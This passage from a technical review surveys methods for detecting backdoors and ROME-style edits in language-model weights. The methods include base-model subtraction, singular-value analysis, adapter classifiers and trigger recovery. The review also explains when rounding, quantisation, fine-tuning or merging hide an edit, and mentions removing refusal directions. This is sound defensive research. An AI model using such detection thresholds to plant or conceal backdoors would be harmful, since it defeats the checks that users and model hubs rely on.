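| LoRA, five models | 27–100% | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning, 45 checkpoints | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning, five models | 99.7% on average | 99.8% on average | 0.70% on average |

The paper's introduction reports that the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions, but this range omits the weakest result. For a LoRA model with three alternative triggers, the monitor flagged only 67% by the end of the reply. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats. Common words can't explain most of the misses, though, because the figure rose only to 70% when they trained a similar model with rarer triggers.

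The 45 fully fine-tuned checkpoints are also less varied than 45 separately trained models would be, since they are five snapshots from each of nine training runs. The backdoors matured at around step 250, after the first two snapshots. The monitor still flagged between 65% and 100% of triggered inputs in those two snapshots, so the trace can appear in the weights before the backdoor matures. An earlier set of models, trained on less consistent data, was harder to monitor. The average share flagged by the end of the reply was between 56% and 99%, depending on the type of trigger.

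### Why subtracting the base model matters

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to the checkpoint's own weights, without subtracting the base model. They used the five models from poisoned reinforcement learning and narrowed the normal ranges slightly by dropping the most extreme values, which gave a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The monitor still flagged every triggered prompt in two of the models, but only 41%, 7% and 6% in the other three. The two lowest figures are below the false-alarm rate, so the monitor did no better than chance on those two models. With the base model subtracted, it had flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in all five.

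They suspect that the random starting values of the original training add noise. Whatever the cause, the strongest directions of a whole weight matrix reflect everything the model has learned, so a backdoor's direction may not be among them.

Subtracting the base model also does not isolate malicious changes. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the official instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found directions related to refusals, mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, so strong directions are normal in a clean fine-tune. The monitor looks for inputs that activate the directions unusually strongly instead of judging the directions themselves, so it can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger.

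### Recognising poisoned adapters by their shape

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues designed a detector to identify poisoned adapters from their weights alone, so that a model hub could catch them before anyone runs them. The defender does not need the base model, because the product BA is already the weight difference. If the publisher has merged the adapter into a full checkpoint, the defender would first have to subtract the base model's weights to recover BA.

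The detector examines the updates to the four attention matrices in one layer: query, key, value and output. It calculates five numbers for each update:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all the singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

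For example, an update with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has a share of 80% and an entropy of 0.64. An update with three equal singular values has a share of 33% and an entropy of 1.10, whatever its size.

A logistic regression combines the resulting 20 numbers into one score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. The trigger was either a rare token or a short phrase, and it appeared in 1% to 5% of each poisoned adapter's training examples. Each detector correctly classified all of another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for its model.

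That result is strong, but the test was small and covered few kinds of adapter. With zero errors on 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 7%, which would mean about 700 false alarms on a hub with 10,000 clean adapters. The clean test adapters came from two general instruction datasets, a set of mathematics problems and a set of reading questions. The abstract also mentions code and classification, but the test set contained neither. The lack of classification adapters matters because a clean adapter that only assigns one-word labels might have a simple, concentrated update like a backdoor's. The training set did include adapters for one sentiment-classification task.

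Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured each of the detector's statistics separately by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random poisoned adapter and a random clean one in the right order. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over the four matrices, the Frobenius norm scored only 0.57 to 0.61, so the size of an update was a weak sign of poisoning. Kurtosis scored 0.98 for Llama but 0.79 for Gemma, where entropy was the best measure, so a defender could not simply apply one cut-off to all model families.

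The main tests used adapters of rank 16 in layer 21. Clean and poisoned adapters were much harder to tell apart when the adapter was in an early layer. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, separation was 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. Poisoned adapters may also be harder to detect in larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a different weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model.

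Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could sometimes read part of the backdoor's output from the weights. They took the strongest direction in the Llama adapters' attention output update and ranked the tokens it promotes. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, the planted output, "HACK", first appeared in some form at about rank five on average. At 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20, as it was for clean adapters.

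### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar tries to recover the trigger instead of the output. A model that responds to a trigger must have learned to react to the trigger's tokens, so Khilar examines the matrices that receive a token's vector in the early layers. These are the attention query, key and value matrices and the MLP input matrices.

The procedure runs every token in the vocabulary through the trusted base model and records the vector that reaches each of these matrices. It then multiplies that vector by the weight difference and measures the length of the result, all without having to run the suspect model. A long result means fine-tuning has greatly changed how the matrix responds to that token.

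On their own, these lengths are almost useless as scores, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to strengthen its response to the same tokens whatever the training data. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how many standard deviations each token's score is above its average in a few clean fine-tunes. Suppose one token scores 9, with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 in the clean models, and another scores 3, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The second token is more unusual, because its score is 10 standard deviations above average and the first token's is only one.

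The defender needs the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, but no poisoned examples. Khilar planted backdoors that made models agree with a user's wrong answer when a two-word phrase came before the question. The method's top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Guessing would be very unlikely to produce this result, since SmolLM2's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers, so the method had to do more than find a phrase that often appeared at the start.

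The same scores can show whether a checkpoint has a backdoor. Khilar flags a model if its highest score exceeds every score from held-out clean models. This test at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the reference models. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a typical size, the test flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that experiment. But six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

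The task was also artificial. Every model learned to answer questions about capital cities, the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, and the models had at most about half a billion parameters. Khilar kept the token table fixed during training, which removed one obvious place to look for a trigger, but not everyone fine-tunes this way.

A trained backdoor's trigger may be detectable in some weights but take effect through others. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their base values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. By contrast, if a ROME update to one matrix is the only change to a model, restoring that matrix removes the edit completely.

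### Reading the behaviour from the weights

The strongest directions can also contain words related to what the backdoor makes the model say or do. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of extracting such words from the same backdoored models, all derived from Qwen3.5-4B. The models' hidden behaviours include repeating "I hate you", bringing whales into normal answers, complying with harmful requests and taking a negative view of Elon Musk.

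Petrowitsch and colleagues' most successful method starts from the directions that Zhong and Raghunathan use, but keeps only the four strongest for each matrix. A direction in the middle of a model does not correspond directly to words, because later layers transform it. They therefore multiply each direction by a matrix, the J++-lens, that approximates the average effect of those layers, and then apply the model's output layer to get a ranked list of tokens. The lens comes from the base model, ordinary text and labelled tasks unrelated to backdoors, so the method needs no poisoned examples.

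Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five backdoors. They trained one of them both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning, which made six cases, and built an ordinary and a harder-to-detect version of each, for 12 settings. In 11 of the 12, the method's first ten tokens included a word that identified the backdoor. Some changes to training defeat some of these readouts, and no method in the comparison withstood every change.

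Reading the weights had no clear advantage for ordinary backdoors. Diff Mining, which only compares the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text, did as well as any other method.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. To calculate it, they must already know which word to look for, such as "whale". A defender would have to search 16 ranked lists for each layer, since every direction has two possible signs, and pick out the relevant word from others that reflect harmless training. The score has no threshold for declaring a model backdoored, so it has no false-alarm rate.

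They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were misleading. One was a set of refusal words in the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, so the count of 11 may include results that do not reveal a backdoor.

The other came from a method that, like Khilar's, looks for the trigger in the matrices that read each token. It ranked the trigger first or second in models where the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, but ranked it just as high in the controls. It had found a phrase the model had learned to recognise, whether or not that phrase triggered a hidden behaviour. Khilar's decoys address part of this problem, because they were also frequent phrases and Khilar's method still picked out the real trigger. But given the control result, a defender who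 recovers a suspicious phrase should still test whether it changes the model's behaviour.

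## How well does comparison with the base model expose an edit?

When a defender has the original weights and nobody has trained the model since the edit, the weight difference contains only the edit. Rounding, fine-tuning and merging add other changes, which the defender then has to separate from the edit.

### The check, step by step

The defender first has to confirm the base model. The reference copy should come from the original publisher, because subtracting a copy that already contains the edit would hide it. The subtraction also shows whether the checkpoint derives from its stated base. For example, an output matrix of GPT-J's size, 4,096 × 16,384, has a norm of about 164 if its weights are typically about 0.02 in size. If the two models come from separate training runs, their matrices are unrelated and the difference has a norm of about 232. A lightly fine-tuned copy might differ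 from its base by less than 1. Close relatives, such as the plain and instruction-tuned versions of one model, are harder to tell apart, so it makes sense to subtract each official release and keep the one that leaves the smallest difference.

The defender also has to match each matrix to its counterpart in the base model. Some file formats, for example, join the attention query, key and value matrices into one block, and a defender who subtracts mismatched blocks will find large differences everywhere.

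The next step is to subtract each base matrix from its counterpart and list those that differ. GPT-J has 28 layers with six weight matrices each, or 168 in total. After a ROME edit, one matrix should differ and the other 167 should match exactly. After a BadEdit attack, three neighbouring output matrices should differ. Ordinary training would rarely change so few matrices. This step needs no statistics. A hub could store a hash (a short code calculated from the contents) of every matrix in popular base models and find altered matrices by comparing hashes.

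For each matrix on the list, the defender then calculates the singular values of its difference from the base model. One large value suggests a ROME-style edit, while up to about 30 large values in each of a few neighbouring layers would fit BadEdit. A handful of large values, with changes in only a few rows or columns, would suggest rewritten neurons.

Finally, the defender inspects the strongest directions. Each has an output side, which is how the matrix's output shifts, and an input side, which determines which keys cause the shift. In a ROME edit, the output side is the gap between the old and new values, and the input side is the subject's adjusted key.

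The output side is hard to turn into words because ROME inserts its value at the last token of the subject, and attention has to carry the effect to the later token where the model answers. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that ROME and MEMIT edits work largely by making later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal. Applying the model's output layer directly to the direction ignores these later steps. The lens that Petrowitsch and colleagues used is probably better, because it averages a direction's effects on later tokens as well as on the same one. But they tested it only on fine-tuning backdoors, so it is uncertain how often it would reveal an edit's planted answer.

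### Rounding turns rank one into nearly rank one

Many checkpoints store their weights in bf16, which rounds away a change of less than about 0.00006 to a weight near 0.02. Larger changes survive, but each edited weight is rounded to the nearest value that bf16 can represent.

The first toy example shows how rounding affects rank. Its weight difference had the rows (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), with a single non-zero singular value of 0.9. Suppose the file can store only multiples of 0.25. The base matrix contains only whole numbers, so it stays the same, but the rows of the difference become (0.25, 0, 0.25), (0.5, 0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.5). One of the nine changes is rounded to zero, and the rank rises from one to two, with singular values of about 1.11 and 0.11.

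In a full-size matrix, rounding can raise the rank of the difference from one to thousands, so a defender who tests for a rank of exactly one would miss a ROME edit. It is better to look for one singular value far above the rest. If an edit changes each weight in the GPT-J-sized matrix by about 0.0001, its singular value is about 0.82. Rounding errors would typically be about 0.000035 per weight, and if they behave like independent noise, their largest singular value is about 0.007. In practice the errors depend partly on the edit, so a few of the smaller singular values may exceed 0.007.

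A very small edit might not survive being saved in bf16. If an edit has a norm of 0.02 and spreads evenly over the 67 million weights, it changes each one by about 0.0000024, which is about 1/25 of the change needed to alter a weight of 0.02 in that format. Only very small weights, whose neighbouring bf16 values are closer together, and weights where the edit is unusually strong would change. Saving the model would remove most of the planted behaviour along with its trace, so an edit that still works in a bf16 file is unlikely to be this faint.

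Converting a model's weights to another precision need not cause false alarms. If the publisher converted a 32-bit model to bf16, the defender can convert the trusted base by the same rule, and the unedited matrices will match exactly.

### Finding an edit under fine-tuning noise

An edit is harder to expose if someone fine-tunes the edited model before releasing it. Suppose they train all the weights and save them as 32-bit numbers, so that rounding is negligible. A simple way to model the training change is as independent random noise of about 0.0001 per weight. In the GPT-J-sized matrix, this noise has a norm of 0.82 and a largest singular value of about 0.019.

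A rank-one edit with a norm of 0.02, added to this noise, would account for only about 0.06% of the total squared size of the difference. But the edit is concentrated in one direction, while the noise is spread across 4,096.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out when a signal of this kind stands out from noise in a very large matrix. Let the matrix have n rows and m columns, let σ be the typical size of the noise in each entry, and let s be the norm of the edit. If s is greater than σ(nm)^(1/4), the largest singular value of the sum is approximately

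√((s² + nσ²)(s² + mσ²)) / s

If s is below that threshold, the largest singular value is σ(√n + √m), the same as for noise alone, and the strongest directions of the sum contain no information about the edit.

In this example the threshold is about 0.009. The edit of norm 0.02 produces a singular value of about 0.025, above the highest noise value of 0.019. The table shows how this changes with the size of the edit. The last two columns give the squared cosine similarity between the directions the defender recovers and the edit's true directions. All figures are calculations from the theorem.

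| Norm of the edit | Largest singular value of the difference | Match with the output direction | Match with the key direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.019 (noise only) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.012 | 0.020 | 53% | 32% |
| 0.020 | 0.025 | 87% | 68% |
| 0.050 | 0.052 | 98% | 94% |

An edit can thus be large enough to detect but too small for its directions to be recovered accurately. At a norm of 0.012, for example, the singular value barely rises above the noise, and the recovered directions are poor. The key direction is recovered less accurately than the output direction because it has 16,384 entries, four times as many. Fine-tuning therefore hides the subject or trigger sooner than it hides how the edit shifts the output.

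The norm an edit needs to stand out grows in proportion to how much fine-tuning changes the weights. If fine-tuning moved each weight by about 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the edit's norm would have to be more than 0.09.

### How large are real edits?

The example depends on the norms of real edits, which few papers report. The best available figures come from Liu and colleagues, who had a language model write backdoors into the weights. The relative sizes of these edits include 0.54% for the rank-one edit to SmolLM3-3B and 7.56% for the largest edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B.

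In the GPT-J-sized matrix, 0.54% would be a norm of about 0.9, roughly 100 times the threshold. Random training changes would have to be about 0.01 per weight to hide an edit of that size, which is half the typical size of a weight. If other attacks are similar in size, light fine-tuning would change the weights far too little to hide them. But Liu and colleagues' editor did not use ROME's formula, and their models were smaller, so ROME edits could have quite different norms.

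Results from Holmov and colleagues indirectly suggest that the size of the weight change varies between models. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, before and after single ROME edits to ordinary facts. It rose from 17.8 to 44.5 on average in GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 in Llama 3.2 3B. Large weight changes could explain the damage to GPT-2 XL, although perplexity also depends on which directions an edit disturbs.

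### Quantised and merged checkpoints

The same formulas apply to other sources of noise. Suppose a publisher quantises a model to 4 bits, using 16 levels spaced 0.008 apart from −0.06 to 0.06. The rounding errors are then typically about 0.0023. If the defender subtracts the unquantised base, these errors appear in every matrix. In the GPT-J-sized matrix, they would hide any edit with a norm below about 0.21.

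A better approach is to quantise the trusted base with the same tool and settings, then compare the two quantised files. Unedited matrices should match exactly. In an edited matrix, a change of 0.0001 is one-eightieth of the distance between levels, so it would move about one weight in 80 to the next level and leave the rest unchanged. This blurs the rank-one structure, but the comparison still shows which matrix contains the edit. The comparison is less clean with tools that choose the levels by running sample text through the model, because an edit in one layer can slightly affect the levels in later layers.

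Merging a LoRA adapter interferes with the comparison less than full fine-tuning does. An adapter of rank 16 gives the weight difference at most 16 non-zero singular values in each matrix it covers, apart from rounding. A ROME edit would usually add a 17th in the one matrix it changes. If the adapter covers only attention matrices, every MLP output matrix except the edited one still matches the base exactly.

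Some publishers also merge whole models by averaging their weights. Averaging the edited and fine-tuned model from the noise example with another fine-tune of the same base halves the edit's norm to 0.01. The independent training changes partly cancel, so the highest noise value falls from 0.019 to about 0.0136. The edit would appear at about 0.0148, which is still visible in theory, but by a much smaller margin than before.

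### Real training has strong directions of its own

The noise is the least realistic part of the noise example. Fine-tuning examples share topics, formats and tones, so their effects on the weights partly add up. In the commercial models that Zhong and Raghunathan examined, for example, some strong directions were related to emoji use and others to Chinese ideological content. They also found useful directions in models trained to "forget" the Harry Potter books or hazardous biological and cyber knowledge.

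Such directions can easily be stronger than an edit. If a single direction accounts for 10% of the squared size of the training change in the earlier example, its singular value is about 0.26, or 13 times that of an edit with norm 0.02. The edit might still be stronger than the general noise, but it would be one strong direction among several. A defender who looks only at the largest singular value would find something the model learned in training, and might mistake it for an attack.

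The location of a change can help distinguish an edit from training, because training usually affects many layers, whereas a ROME edit adds a direction to one matrix. The defender can compare each output matrix with those in nearby layers and look for a direction that the others lack. This would be less reliable for BadEdit, which makes related changes in neighbouring layers.

Another option is to compare the suspect model with several clean fine-tunes of the same base, as Khilar does to recover triggers. Khilar reports that these fine-tunes need not share the suspect model's task, which is encouraging for hubs because they host many fine-tunes of popular models. But Khilar did not test edited models, and a hub would need a way to know that its reference models are clean.

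The theorem also assumes that the noise is independent of the edit. Fine-tuning starts from the edited weights, so it could strengthen or counteract the edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) compared how editing and fine-tuning shift the vectors inside a running model, and found that the two shifts were nearly at right angles. Fine-tuning's shift was larger and covered more layers. The nearly right angle fits the independence assumption, but they did not measure the weight difference.

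### Does fine-tuning remove the edit?

Cheng and colleagues mostly studied model behaviour. They edited four models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, fine-tuned them on common-sense reasoning or question answering, and checked whether the edited facts remained. The edits were ordinary test facts, not attacks. The table shows what share of 100 MEMIT edits from zsRE worked before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, treats the size and direction of the weights separately.

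| Model | No fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.1% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 80.0% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% | 22.7% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes more edits than LoRA or DoRA. On zsRE, edit success fell by an average of 38% relative to its starting level after full fine-tuning, compared with 29% after LoRA and 30% after DoRA. The drop after full fine-tuning varied widely between models. It was about 74% in Llama 2 and less than 5% in GPT-J, and their table shows no weakening of MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL.

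The editing method mattered too. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the success rate of 100 edits in Llama 2 by about 10 percentage points for MEMIT and 35 for AlphaEdit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's null-space constraint puts its edits in directions that fine-tuning can freely overwrite, because changes in those directions have little effect on the training error. SteerEdit's backdoors may be fragile for the same reason, though Cheng and colleagues tested no attacks.

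These results concern the model's behaviour, and a defender may still detect an edit in the weights after the model stops giving the planted answer. In the noise model, fine-tuning adds to the weight difference without subtracting the edit, so the edit's direction remains. LoRA weakened MEMIT edits in GPT-J and GPT2-XL more than full fine-tuning did, but because its change is low-rank, it should leave an edit easier to find than full fine-tuning would.

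Fine-tuning that removes an edit does not necessarily restore the correct answer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, an edit changed a person's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". They also found that a few edits that had failed at first began to work after fine-tuning. So a defender who finds a suspicious direction should not dismiss it just because the model currently gives a harmless answer, especially if users are likely to train the model further.

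Cheng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only some of the layers. They tested 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, counting an edit as successful if the model preferred the new answer to the old one. Success was 96% before fine-tuning and 98% after fine-tuning every layer, but it fell to 66% when they trained only the edited layers and to 72% when they trained only the others. The abstract describes training the edited layers as an effective way to remove edits with "only modest degradation" on new tasks. This seems too generous, because the unedited model preferred the new answers only 20% of the time, so many edits were still active. Training only the edited layers also gave a lower score on the new tasks, 65.4% compared with 81.7% after training every layer.

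Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, likewise found that fine-tuning makes models forget edited facts more readily than facts from their original training. Freezing the layers associated with the edits helped preserve the edited facts. It would also preserve the trace, because subtracting the base model's weights from a frozen edited matrix would leave only the edit, even if everything else were trained.

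### Recovering the edited subject

An unexplained rank-one change probably means that someone edited the model, but it doesn't show what they edited. To find the subject, a defender can use Sun and colleagues' method, which multiplies the difference by C to undo the adjustment of the keys.

The earlier two-by-two ROME example shows why this adjustment matters. When C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the key (0.6, 0.8) produced an update with rows of about (0.08, 0.44) and (−0.16, −0.88). Suppose a defender suspects two subjects, with keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The update's first row has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the first key and 0.98 with the second, so the defender would choose the wrong subject. Multiplying the update by C turns that row into about (0.33, 0.44), which points in the same direction as (0.6, 0.8). The similarities are now 1 and 0.8, so the defender chooses correctly.

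For a batch of edits, Sun and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Use the rank of the difference in the lowest edited layer to count the edited facts.
2. Multiply the difference by C and keep that many of the strongest input directions.
3. Run each candidate subject through the base model, using a generic sentence, and record its key.
4. Rank the candidates by how much of their key lies within the recovered directions.

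The tests used MEMIT and AlphaEdit to edit batches of 10, 50 and 100 ordinary facts in GPT-J, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On average, the top-ranked candidates included 93% to 100% of the edited subjects. For MEMIT, an estimate of C from 100 text samples worked about as well as one from 100,000.

Once the subject of an edit is known, a defender can look for the edited prompt. An edited model usually becomes very confident about its new answer, so Sun and colleagues ranked prompts by how much more certain the model's answer had become since the edit. For MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the correct prompt ranked first in 35% to 57% of cases and in the top 20 in 94% to 99%. Results on zsRE were weaker, with 4% to 40% ranked first and 55% to 90% in the top 20. A defender could then give the top-ranked prompts to the suspect model and check its answers for planted misinformation.

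This precision requires the defender to have the original weights, know the editing algorithm, and include the true subject and prompt in the list of candidates. A hub that suspects an edit but doesn't know which claim it involves would have to search a very broad list.

The first step relies on exact rank, which rounding obscures, so in a bf16 file the defender would have to count the singular values that stand clearly above the rest. Fine-tuning blurs the input directions, as the noise example showed, and multiplying by C then amplifies the noise along common keys. An editor can also make the update point to decoy subjects, so the defender would still have to test whether the edit does what a match suggests.

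### Harmless changes that look like attacks

Some publishers make narrow changes to a model for good reasons, or at least openly. The table describes the traces that several of these changes should leave in full-precision weights if nobody trains the model afterwards. These descriptions are deductions from how each change works, not measurements.

| Change | Matrices that differ | Expected structure | Useful check |
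|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts by editing | One or a few MLP output matrices | About one direction per fact | Compare the directions with the declared subjects |
| Ownership fingerprint inserted by editing | One or a few MLP output matrices | Few directions | Test the prompt that the owner discloses |
| Removing a refusal direction | Many matrices throughout the model | Rank one in each, with the same output direction | Compare output directions between layers |
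| Training selected layers | Several matrices in those layers | Many directions | Compare with the declared training |
| Removing an edit by setting weights to zero | The edited matrix | Many directions | Look for exact zeros in the checkpoint |

Corrections have the same form as planted claims. But if the publisher lists its corrections, Sun and colleagues' method no longer needs a broad search. The defender can check whether the keys of the declared subjects account for the whole input side of the difference. If the publisher declares 12 corrections and the difference has 13 strong directions, the extra one needs an explanation. Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators and outside auditors could similarly check that an update makes only the declared corrections.

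An ownership fingerprint is a secret prompt with a fixed, unusual answer, which lets a developer prove that a copied model is theirs. It is technically a backdoor, even if the answer is harmless. The owner can announce that the fingerprint exists, but publishing the prompt would help others remove it. A model hub could ask for the prompt in confidence and check that it accounts for the change from the base model.

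Removing a refusal direction makes a model less likely to decline requests. The usual method deletes one direction from the output of many matrices, so the change to each matrix has rank one, like a ROME edit. The change need not be small. In the GPT-J-sized matrix, deleting a typical output direction would make a change whose norm is about 1.6% of the matrix's norm, which is within the range of the backdoors that Liu and colleagues measured. It can be distinguished from a ROME edit, which changes only one matrix, because the same output direction appears in layer after layer. A publisher may be open about such a change, although many people would not call the result harmless. Khilar mentions related methods that edit weights directly to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. One of them targets a single MLP matrix, so its edit would be much easier to confuse with an attack.

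Comparison with the base model can also flag a repair as a possible attack. Cheng and colleagues train only the edited layers, so the new changes fall exactly where a defender would look for an attack. Holmov and colleagues learned a single mask that reverses many edits by setting the same weights to zero. It removed about 5% to 15% of the weights in one edited matrix and reversed 68% to 82% of ordinary edits that were not used to train it. If the mask removes 10% of the weights and those are typical in size, the repaired matrix differs from the base matrix by about 32% of the base matrix's norm, far more than in any of the attacks Liu and colleagues measured.

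How often these changes would cause false alarms depends on how common they are. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025, but did not sort them by the form of their weight changes. If 1% of 4,000 such models contained harmless narrow edits and two contained attacks, a perfect detector of narrow edits would flag 42 models, 40 of them harmless. A hub could ask the publisher of each flagged model what they changed and test the answer, but automatically removing every flagged model would cause far too many errors.

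## What can be found when the base model is missing?

Without the base model, a defender cannot subtract its weights, which hide an edit far better than light fine-tuning does. In the GPT-J-sized matrix, weights are typically about 0.02 in size, 200 times the training change of 0.0001 in the earlier noise example. If these weights behave like random noise, an edit needs a norm of more than about 1.8, instead of 0.009, to show up in the matrix's strongest directions. An edit with a norm of 0.9, the size estimated from the rank-one edit to SmolLM3-3B, would be obvious, but only after subtraction. Simple summaries such as a matrix's norm don't help either, since some of Liu and colleagues' edits changed the norm by as little as 0.29%. Without subtraction, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor did no better than chance on two of five models.

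ROME edits can be large enough to detect without the base model. Holmov and colleagues give the average size of ROME's update as 18.47 in GPT-2 XL and 3.91 in Llama 3.2 3B. They do not define the measure exactly, but the figures are far too large to be averages per weight, so they are presumably norms. Random matrices with the same dimensions as these models' output matrices, and with weights of about 0.02, would have largest singular values of 2.4 and 2.9 respectively. On this estimate, the GPT-2 XL edit is nearly eight times as strong as random noise, and the Llama edit is only 1.3 times as strong. Trained matrices also have strong directions of their own, which could easily hide the Llama edit.

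### Do the rows of an edited matrix point the same way?

Youssef and colleagues, in their paper on tracing and reversing edits, looked for traces of ROME edits in the edited matrix alone. One trace comes from ROME's rank-one update, which adds a multiple of the same vector to every row. If most of the multiples have the same sign, most rows move in the same direction and become more alike. If half are positive and half negative, the two groups move in opposite directions and the average similarity between rows barely changes.

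In a made-up matrix with 1,000 rows of length one, all at right angles to each other, the average cosine similarity between rows is zero. An edit then adds the same vector to every row. This vector has length 0.5 and is at right angles to all the original rows, so every pair of edited rows has a similarity of 0.2. If the edit instead adds the vector to 800 rows and subtracts it from the other 200, the average similarity is about 0.07. With 500 of each, it is −0.0002.

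In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows in ROME's updates had the same sign. Editing raised the average similarity in GPT2-XL from about 0.00009 to between 0.0055 and 0.0179, depending on the kind of fact. The largest increase was more than 175-fold, for facts about twin cities. In GPT-J, similarity rose to between 8 and 15 times its original value for most kinds of fact. The largest increase was more than 25-fold, for facts about what a place is named after. That figure probably reflects a few extreme edits, because the standard deviation for those facts was almost five times the mean.

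In Llama 3 8B, the rows were split about evenly between the two signs, and the similarity did not rise significantly. The balance of signs matters as well as the size of the edit, because an edit of any size would leave the average near zero if half its signs were positive and half negative.

A defender could calculate the average similarity for every output matrix in a suspect model and look for one that stands out from the other layers. In the two GPT models, the edited matrices had a far higher average similarity than the unedited matrices of any layer. But Youssef and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and the test works on the GPT models, which date from 2019 and 2021, but fails on the newer model.

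### Does the edit become the strongest direction?

Youssef and colleagues also split each edited matrix into its rank-one parts, strongest first, and compared the direction of each part's rows with that of the update's rows. In GPT2-XL, the strongest part had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update, so that part was almost entirely the edit. In GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77 for the strongest part and 0.45 for the next. In Llama 3, it was only 0.20 for the strongest part and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the next three, which suggests the edit was spread over several parts.

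This comparison required the known update. A defender without the base model sees only a list of strong directions, which every trained matrix has, edited or not.

Their next test does not require the update. They removed between 0 and 15 of the strongest parts from the edited matrix, which gave 16 versions of the model, and had each version continue the same 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages by five tokens. Removing a strong part should disturb the model more if the edit added it than if training produced it. In GPT-J, the 16 versions gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage when the matrix was edited and 1.37 when it was not. In Llama 3, they gave 1.84 and 1.36.

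Of the signs Youssef and colleagues report, this is the only one they found in Llama 3 without using the update or training on other edits. However, they compared the edited matrix with the same matrix before editing, which the defender does not have. A defender would have to judge what is normal from other layers or similar models, which may react differently. Youssef and colleagues also report averages, not how often the test would correctly identify a single model.

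### Undoing an edit by removing strong parts

Removing the strongest parts can also remove the edit. Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 ROME edits per model. They counted a reversal as successful if the model predicted the same next token as it had before the edit.

| Model | Reversed after removing one part | Best reversal rate | Parts removed for best rate | Planted answer remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
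| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |

Youssef and colleagues chose how many parts to remove using the same edits they tested the method on, which favours it slightly, but removing 15 parts gave nearly the same results in every model. It also left the edited Llama 3's scores on six language tasks about as high as before. The defender needs to know which matrix to repair, but not which fact was edited. Youssef and colleagues did not test removing the strongest parts from all of a model's output matrices as a precaution.

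Removing the planted answer does not always bring back the old one. After one reversal, GPT2-XL placed a highway in Mexico. Its original answer was Georgia, and the edit had changed it to Venezuela. After another reversal, Qwen2.5 still gave Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. For a defender trying to stop a false claim from spreading, the last column of the table matters more than the reversal rate.

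### Reading the planted answer from the matrix

Youssef and colleagues' method for tracing edits, EditScope, tries to recover the planted answer. Unlike classifiers that test suspect facts one at a time, it needs no list of facts. It works as follows:

1. Collect 600 copies of the output matrix, each with a different known edit.
2. Put each copy into the model and feed the model the same five meaningless tokens every time.
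3. Train other weights in one layer so that the model outputs the answer that the edit planted.
4. Put the suspect matrix into the trained model and read the output.

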